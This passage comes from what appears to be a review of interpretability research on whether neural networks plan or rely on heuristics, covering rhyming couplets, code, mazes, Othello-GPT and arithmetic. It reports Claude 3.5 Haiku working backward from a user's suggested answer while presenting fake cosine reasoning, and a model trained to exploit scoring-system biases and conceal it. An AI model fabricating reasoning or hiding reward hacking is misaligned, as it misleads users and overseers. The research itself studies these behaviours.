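Results in the other languages were mixed. In Spanish, no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and few planning features were active. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that depends on the noun, much as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". In ten such sentences, the researchers replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. The models switched to the new noun's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did so more often. Direct effects alone had about half the effect, so the simpler explanation seems to account for part of the Chinese results.

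In all these tasks, the later word determines only one earlier word, usually the one right before it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing, which supplies the correct "an" even when a model would have written "a", reduces the pressure to learn even this limited planning. If so, reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure to plan.

### Whether the line fits the rhyme

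A couplet is a harder test because the rhyme is several words away. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and asked the Qwen-3 models to add a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound.

Its usual circuit looks more like improvisation than Haiku's does. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It began the second line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line activated and made the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brought over features for the "-ayed" sound. When the researchers amplified the end-of-line features early in the second line, the larger models rhymed more than two words early.

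They then changed the rhyme by suppressing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and amplifying those from a couplet with a different sound. The larger models ended their second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features meet the first condition. The rest of the line also changed, and in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters it changed more than it does with random sampling alone.

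A changed line need not be a better fit for the new rhyme. To find out whether it was, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one, and had the model fill it in:

| Line to complete | Are the rhyme features still changed? | Last word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | New rhyme, about as often as for the changed line |
| Changed | Yes | New rhyme, about as often as for the original line |
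| Original | No | Old rhyme, nearly 100% |
| Changed | No | Old rhyme, nearly 60% |

If the model had written the changed line to lead up to the new rhyme, the second row should be higher than the first, but it isn't. The last two rows look more favourable to planning, since the original line goes better with the old rhyme. But the researchers used only couplets that originally rhymed, which pushes the third row towards 100%. They conclude that these models plan forward but not backward when they write couplets, though they note that the larger models' results lean slightly towards backward planning.

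They did find some planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, features for a particular word, such as "night", were active in the 14-billion-parameter model before it wrote "in the night". Activating such features in the middle of simple children's stories sometimes produced a phrase that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of attempts produced text that contained the word, made sense and adapted the context.

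### A conflicting result from 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhymes, they recorded the model's activations at the end of 85 first lines. To steer from one rhyme to another, they took the difference between the two averages and added it at a single position:

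$$\mathbf{s} = 1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{old}})$$

When steered towards a new rhyme, most models produced it about as often as they normally rhymed. Given a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

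To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second. For example, they cut "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to "And stood for years, enduring every". If a model sees only this fragment and still tends to add a word that rhymes with "trick", the fragment itself must lead towards that rhyme. All 23 models added a rhyming word more often than chance. This also happened with lines written under steering, at rates close to those for ordinary lines.

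The two tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, and the steering pushed it towards the new rhyme whichever line it was completing. This could hide a small contribution from the line itself. Maar and colleagues removed every source of information about the rhyme except the line, so their test can detect a weaker effect.

Their test is also more open to another explanation. First lines that rhyme with "light" often end in words like "night" and "bright", so the average of their activations may encode a topic as well as a sound. A model steered towards that topic might write about something golden and bathed in light without choosing a rhyme. The same could happen without steering if the first line's topic carries over into the second.

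The two studies may disagree less about how far ahead the models plan. Maar and colleagues examined four couplets by Gemma 2 9B at the point where steering made the second line diverge, two to five words from its end. At these points, copying the steered outputs of just two attention heads into an unsteered run recovered 59% to 93% of the steering's effect. The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout, but usually affect word choice only towards the end of the second. This is closer to preparing a closing phrase than to composing a whole line around its last word, as Haiku seems to have done with "rabbit".

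Maar and colleagues also steered models at the question mark of questions with one-word answers. Steering from "eye" to "heart" made "an" less common and "a" more common before the answer. Shifts of this kind appeared in all 23 models, even the small Qwen-3 models, which had always written "a" on Hanna and Ameisen's task. The shifts may not reflect planning, because an average over questions about eyes could contain a push towards "an" as well as a representation of "eye". Hanna and Ameisen tried to exclude this kind of direct effect by freezing the other features.

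### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that could find planning without knowing in advance where to look. They call a feature a plan for a later token if it meets two criteria:

- The later token is among those that the feature's output most directly promotes.
- Suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later one, and removes the later token from the text.

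A feature that promotes a later token counts as improvisation if it matters only immediately before the model writes that token. If suppressing the feature produces nonsense, or the later token already appears in the prompt, the case is undecided.

They applied this to Gemma 2 2B, another Google model. Given the carrot couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. Features for sounds and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined to produce "habit" only at the last position. A model can therefore finish this couplet without planning, although Haiku planned it. However, this result comes from one couplet, and the features covered only the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons, so the analysis could have missed a plan.

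The researchers then took 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. One of the planned tasks asks for the *n*th tetrahedral number, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Before writing the first bracket of the formula, the model already had active features for the "2" in (*n* + 2). Suppressing those features made the model write a recursive function that gave wrong answers.

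This example shows how easily a feature can pass the test. The second criterion requires that the intermediate text change, but not that the original text suited the later token. Almost any disturbance that makes the model write the program differently will also remove the "2". The earliest feature that Nainani and colleagues identified was active on the word "find" in the instructions. If the task asks for a function "to find" the number, as its wording elsewhere suggests, the model had not yet read which number it should find, so the feature could hardly have been a plan for this formula. The researchers also report that some features met both criteria although most of the tokens those features promoted were unrelated to the task.

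The base model, the version before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral numbers, its features for both "2" and a minus sign were active, and it wrote an incorrect formula, 1 + 2(*n* − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one. As with "rabbit" and "habit", two continuations seem to have competed. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

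### Text that a probe can predict

Studies that rely on probes accept weaker evidence of planning. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models write stories in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used probes on the prompt's activations to predict properties of the text that followed, and treated successful prediction as planning. Hanna and Ameisen's hypothetical model that only prints even numbers would also pass such a test.

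Hanna and Ameisen ran a version of the experiment with stories, because a story is less predictable than a list of even numbers. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. They then used a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. The probe did well on Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the original study, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7, and nearly as well on two of the Qwen-3 models.

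They then replaced all the activations at that last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had already chosen its animal there, the new story should contain the other animal. This happened less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change. One possible reason is that the probe was detecting the setting. If a story starts at a pond, one can guess that a frog will appear even if the model hasn't chosen an animal yet.

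The negative result also has limits, because the edit worked somewhat better on Llama 3 and a plan stored at several tokens could survive a change to one of them. But Hanna and Ameisen add that the sentences show little sign of preparation. For example, one story introduces "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would also fit a cat or a squirrel.

### Working back from an answer

The closest example to backward chaining in these studies is a faulty calculation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5. The model can't compute this cosine unaided. In the prompt, the user said they had done the calculation by hand and got 4.

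The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5, and arrived at 4. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755. In the graph for the 8 in 0.8, features for the suggested answer, 4, combine with features for dividing by 5 to activate features for "4/5 = 0.8", which promote the 8. The model thus worked backward from the suggested answer, dividing it by 5 to get 0.8, and presented the result as if it had calculated the cosine.

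Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, its written reasoning ended at those answers instead. A second prompt required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, and it got the right result whatever answer the user suggested. So, at least in these two prompts, the model worked backward only when it could not calculate the answer directly.

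Lindsey and colleagues describe both this case and the "rabbit" couplet as working backward from a goal, which they note is sometimes called backward chaining. The term fits the arithmetic better, because there the model computes the one value from which the next step leads to the goal, whereas with "rabbit" it only has to find words that go well with an animal. But the arithmetic requires only one backward step. To get 4 from 5 × cos(23423) + 1, the model would have to go back from 4 to 3 and then from 3 to 0.6, so a problem like this could test whether it uses the result of one backward step as the starting point for another.

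Logic puzzles offer a similar case without the deception. *A Implies B* (2024) gave three open models puzzles such as this one:

- Rules: If A or B is true, then C is true. If D is true, then E is true.
- Facts: A and D are true, and B is false.
- Question: is C true or false?

The models had to write a short proof, starting with the fact that settles the question, here "A is true". To produce that first "A", a model has to find the right rule and then the right fact. In Gemma 2 9B, four groups of attention heads do this in order:

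| Group | Layer of a typical head | Where it mainly attends |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19 | The conclusion of the rule the question is about |
| Rule-moving | 23 | The position of the question, to carry the rule onward |
| Fact-processing | 26 | The sentence that states the relevant fact |
| Decision | 30 | The letter that should start the proof |

To test whether these four groups were enough, the study let 13 heads from them run normally and fixed all other heads to their outputs for a different question. The model kept 94% of its preference for the right letter, but it lost most or all of that preference when any one of the groups was left out.

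Like MYCIN, the model finds the rule relevant to the question before it checks the facts. The rules and facts come before the question, so the model could have worked out the values of C and E while reading them, but it does most of the processing only after the question appears. *A Implies B* calls this "lazy" reasoning. Three-layer transformers trained only on these puzzles don't delay processing in the same way, and a probe can decode part of the answer from their second layer. A transformer can therefore learn to solve the puzzle without starting from the question.

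Each question needs only one rule, so again the model never has to repeat the backward step. If A had been the conclusion of another rule, the study could have tested whether the same heads performed the backward step again. It lists longer chains as future work.

### What a circuit for one prompt leaves out

A feature circuit explains one output on one prompt, and researchers tend to publish the circuits that make sense. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their examples existence proofs. The "rabbit" couplet therefore shows that Haiku can plan a line, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

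The graphs also treat attention as fixed. They show what information moved between two positions, but not why the model attended to one position over another. In the cosine example, they can't show why the model used the suggested answer at all, which is arguably the most important question. In the Qwen-3 couplets, the features that mark the end of a line matter largely because they redirect attention, so Hanna and Ameisen had to establish their role with separate experiments. When they redirected the attention of the five most affected heads, the models rhymed much less often.

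A model may not use the same circuit to plan in different tasks. Maar and colleagues found that the two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen similarly think that models learn to plan one task at a time, depending on how much each kind of planning reduces their errors. Finding that a model plans ahead when choosing between "a" and "an" is therefore weak evidence that it plans in other tasks.

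Goals that last longer than a sentence are even harder to trace, because no single output token marks them. Lindsey and colleagues studied one favourable case, a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to seek high scores from the flawed scoring system used in its training and to conceal that it was doing so. Features for the scoring system's biases were active in all 100 test dialogues, whatever the topic. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and suppressing the features cut the model's probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

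Another bias was towards including chocolate in recipes. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate", but mostly through connections from ordinary cooking features that bypassed the features for the biases. Training had directly rewarded this habit, which it had not done for the verses, and the model seems to have stored the habit as a rule. The researchers knew what they were looking for in this model, and they warn that finding nothing wrong in another model with their method would be only very modest evidence that it was safe.

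## Heuristics that look like reasoning from a goal

Simple rules like the one about chocolate can even get a system through a maze it has never seen.

### Solving a maze by erasing dead ends

The maze below has 12 cells, and the lines are open passages. It has no loops, so only one route connects the start, 9, to the goal, 4.

```
 1 ── 2    3 ── 4  (goal)
 │         │
 5 ── 6 ── 7    8
 │         │    │
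 9   10 ─ 11 ─ 12
(start)
```

Dead-end filling solves it by repeatedly erasing every cell that has only one exit, except the start and the goal:

| Round | Cells erased | New dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 8, 10 | 1, 12 |
| 2 | 1, 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | None |

The remaining cells, 9, 5, 6, 7, 3 and 4, are the route. Erasing a dead end never breaks the route, because a route that entered it would have to come straight back out. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) points out that erasing a dead end can also leave the next cell with a single exit, so that cell becomes a dead end and is erased too.

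Each erasure in this method depends only on how many exits a cell has left. The goal, cell 4, matters only because it is exempt from erasure, and the method never computes what leads to it. The tree-climbing transformer's preference for nodes with children applies a similar idea once.

Even so, dead-end filling still works when the goal moves. If the goal is cell 8, the method erases cells 2, 4 and 10, then 1 and 3, which leaves the route from 9 to 8. It also works after any rearrangement of the walls that doesn't create a loop. It is therefore a form of planning, though not backward chaining.

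Opening a passage between 4 and 8 would show how this method differs from reasoning backward from the goal. There would then be two routes from 7 to 4, one through 3 and a longer one through 11, 12 and 8. The method would erase 2 and 10, then 1, and then stop with both routes intact, because every remaining cell except the start would have at least two exits. An agent that worked back from 4 one step at a time would reach 7 through 3 after two steps, and so would find the shorter route.

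Editing an intermediate step would also distinguish the two methods. If an edit prevented cell 8 from being erased in the original maze, cells 11 and 12 would keep two exits each, and the output would include a useless branch. The same edit shouldn't affect a chain that runs back from cell 4 through cells 3, 7, 6 and 5.

### A network that fills dead ends, mostly

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a 2023 experiment that led to the later work on Sokoban. Its author trained a convolutional network on small mazes. The network applies the same layers repeatedly, so one can run it for longer on a larger maze and watch its output change. Over 40 repetitions, dead ends turned dark and the darkness spread along the corridors. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes such a network in much the same way.

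The proposed account also includes a bright signal that spreads from the start and the goal. Filling pauses at a junction until all but one of the corridors have filled, then continues with a bright signal if any of them is bright. If this is right, part of the process grows from the goal, but the account is a rough reading of the output on one maze.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested a network of the same design, DT-Net, much more thoroughly. It has 0.78 million parameters, and they trained it on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 pixels (five cells wide). With 3,000 repetitions, it solved all 100 test mazes at each size up to 99 × 99 pixels (50 cells wide).

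DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly once the mazes had loops, and running it for longer didn't help. Its wrong answers still contained the loops, as those of dead-end filling do, so Knutson and colleagues compared the two methods on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. Their outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes. The shared errors are more informative than the shared correct answers, since any correct solver would give the same answer in a maze with only one route.

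DT-Net no longer matches dead-end filling when the start has more than one exit. Dead-end filling still solves such mazes, but DT-Net's accuracy on the smallest size dropped from 100% to 72%, and it was lower the more exits the start had. Every training maze had started at a dead end. The network seems to have learned something close to dead-end filling that also relies on the start looking as it did in training.

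Training on a few mazes with loops greatly improved accuracy, but as the training mazes gained more loops, the networks became worse at solving larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues could not match these networks to any algorithm.

One suggestion is that DT-Net's failures may be a case of goal misgeneralization. That seems too loose a use of the term, and "shortcut" describes the network's method better. The method produces the route only when the maze has no loops, and nothing indicates that the network pursues some other goal when there are loops.

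### A coin that the agent may not represent

The CoinRun agent is a clearer case of a system that only appears to seek a goal. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is always at the far right of the level during training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignores it and keeps heading right.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried to make such an agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. They ran each method on 1,000 levels. When they used the agent's uncertainty about its next action as the signal, it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and this worked less well than asking at random moments.

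To find out why, they trained two helper policies to decide when to call the expert. Unlike the agent, the helpers were trained on levels with the coin in random places. One received the game's image as input, and the other received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer.

| What the helper sees | Asks for help when the coin is present | When it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The game's image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
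| The agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that saw the activations tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it had to rely on ledges because the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

This evidence is indirect. Both helpers got the coin more reliably than any other method, so if ledges were enough, the second helper would have gained little by learning from a faint trace of the coin. The coin might also be easier to detect in an earlier layer. In the maze-solving mouse, the channels that track the cheese are about halfway through the network. Training probes for the coin's position on several layers would be a more direct test.

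Moving the coin already shows that the coin doesn't drive the agent's actions, but the agent might still represent it. Neither this result nor a test for that representation would show whether the agent plans, since it could be working out a series of jumps to reach the wall.

### Rules that add up to a board or a sum

Some other cases don't involve planning, but they show how a collection of local rules can look like an organised method. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from sequences of random legal moves. A linear probe can recover from its activations whether each square is empty and, if not, which player's disc is on it. If researchers edit those activations to represent a different board, the network predicts moves that are legal on that board. These results make it look as if the network works out the state of the board and then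 applies the rules of the game.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, examined how the network does these two things. One neuron implements this rule: if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. When the rule is wrong, later layers have to correct the board. The rule applies only to those squares, not to the same arrangement elsewhere.

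The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. For 75.2% of the 1,036 disc arrangements that can make a move legal, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects the arrangement, or a group of arrangements including it, with an F1 score above 0.99. Removing such neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected the other moves. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact method.

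Othello-GPT gives good evidence of intermediate steps, because it represents the board and editing that representation changes its moves. This shows that the network uses the representation, but not how the network computes it. Exposing the local rules requires shifting the same arrangement of discs to another part of the board and checking whether the same components respond.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models use a bag of heuristics to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They studied Llama3-8B most closely, using activation patching to identify a circuit that retained 96% of the model's performance when they replaced everything outside it with average activations. In the second half of the model, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total.

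Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 160, and a third raises the scores of numbers that end in 8. If each neuron adds one point, only 158 gets three points, so the three imprecise rules together produce the exact answer.

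An automatic method matched 91% of the most important neurons to types of heuristic that the researchers had defined in advance. A neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic should cover, so the labels are approximate. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the relevant prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on other prompts.

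The model had more relevant neurons for the prompts it got wrong than for those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. But on the prompts it got wrong, these neurons together pushed slightly less strongly toward the correct number.

Editing an intermediate step would distinguish a pure bag of heuristics, which has no borrowing step, from written subtraction. Someone who subtracts 68 from 226 on paper has to borrow from the tens column to get the last digit, 8. If a model represented this borrow and someone deleted it, the model should answer 168 instead of 158.

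The finding may depend on how the models tokenize numbers. Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, while written subtraction requires separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

### Accurate predictions without the law behind them

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing a model for underlying structure without looking inside it, by fine-tuning it on a small amount of new data and seeing how it generalises.

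One of their models learned to predict the moves of an agent on a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on some labelled sequences. A model that relies on the agent's position should then give these two sequences the same label. Let *φ(x)* be the true state after sequence *x*, and *m(x)* the label that the fine-tuned model predicts. Over many random labellings, the test measures

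$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(m(x)=m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P\big(m(x)=m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

A model that gave every sequence the same label would do perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. The published scores use a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

| Model | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
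|---|---|---|
| Transformer, line of five positions | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design), same line | 0.782 | 0.921 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Transformer, Othello, without training on games | 0.708 | 0.843 |

In the task of moving along a line, the transformer always ranked a legal move first, but it often treated two routes to the same position differently. Training on 20 million Othello games didn't make the transformer any more likely to use the state of the board in a new task.

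The models seem to generalise partly based on which moves are legal. They treated different states more alike when both had the same legal moves. A model fine-tuned to output the whole board made errors, but its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict orbits in simulated solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the laws didn't include the distance between the planet and its sun. When the same program analysed a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

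Neither the planets nor the random Othello games involve a goal, so these results concern only how rules can imitate structure. They also show what a model learns from new data, which may differ from what it was computing before. During fine-tuning, the model might pick up an easy feature even if it also represents the full state.

### A good map and a wrong turn

A model that gives taxi directions comes closer to planning. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and some models usually found the shortest route.

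But legal moves are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that chose one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Researchers forced the taxi models to take detours, and the models' route-finding broke down. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes, and the maps contained impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that the models were very far from having learned the real map.

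One of these models, the one trained on random walks, does have a good map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined its internal representations in *World Modeling in Transformers* and could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the taxi's encoded position to put it next to its destination, the model's next move reached the destination in at least one test case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. When they inserted the representation of an intersection and gave the model a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets.

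The illegal turns came from the model losing track of its position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of its activation space, so if the signal for the true position weakens, the representation of another intersection can replace it. This happens mainly late in a long ride when the destination is still far away. In Beckmann and colleagues' version of the detour test, 25.6% of rides included an illegal move. Strengthening the signal for the true position made illegal moves less likely. A system with a sound map can therefore still fail a test with new obstacles.

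Their analysis also weakens the inference, drawn from the Othello results, that a model that groups states by their legal moves has lost track of which state it is in. In the taxi model, intersections with the same legal moves have similar representations, but a researcher can still tell the individual intersections apart.

The model could have a good map without planning. It chooses between legal moves using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination and favours moves that way. When they set the compass to a different direction, the taxi followed it for the next 12 moves. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

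The compass is therefore a causal goal representation. But in a street grid, a taxi that always takes the legal turn closest to the direction of its destination will usually get there without working out any of the intersections in between. A useful test would use a destination behind a park or a dead-end street, where the right first turn leads away from the destination. A planner should make that turn, while a model that relied only on its compass would head toward the obstacle.

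### Whether the difference is one of degree

One could object that planning and heuristics aren't opposites, because a planner can consist of local rules, as the Sokoban network's kernels show. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls its maze solver "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is very limited. On this view, a heuristic differs from a planner only in how many situations it can handle.

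Local rules may also be the best that a given architecture allows. This argument about transformers comes from comments on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Suppose Othello-GPT finishes working out the board in layer 5. When it processes the next move, its early layers can't read that board, because they only have access to what the early layers produced at previous positions. The model therefore can't simply update the last board, as a person would, and many approximate rules that correct one another may be close to the best solution.

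The objection is right that all these networks add up the outputs of many simple parts, so finding simple rules inside one can't show that it doesn't plan. How the rules combine matters more. DT-Net applies the same rule to every square and uses the result of each round as the input to the next. It can therefore go from mazes five cells wide to mazes 50 cells wide with more repetitions and no extra parameters. By contrast, Othello-GPT's rule about A4 doesn't apply one row down. The arithmetic neurons mostly add their outputs to a total, but some prepare information for later layers, so the difference isn't absolute.

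Testing a network on deeper problems is a good way to find out how its rules combine. A network that repeats one rule should keep working until it runs out of layers or its signal fades, while one with a separate rule for each case should fail soon after the problems exceed the depths it trained on. But this test can't show whether the network uses the goal, because the copying rule in the path-star puzzles can follow an arm of any length without using it.

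A single scale from heuristic to planner would be misleading. Dead-end filling works on mazes of any size without a chain from the goal, while the tree-climbing transformer has such a chain but can extend it by only five edges. Because DT-Net fills dead ends, it will probably fail on a maze five cells wide with a single loop, even though it scores perfectly on mazes 50 cells wide.
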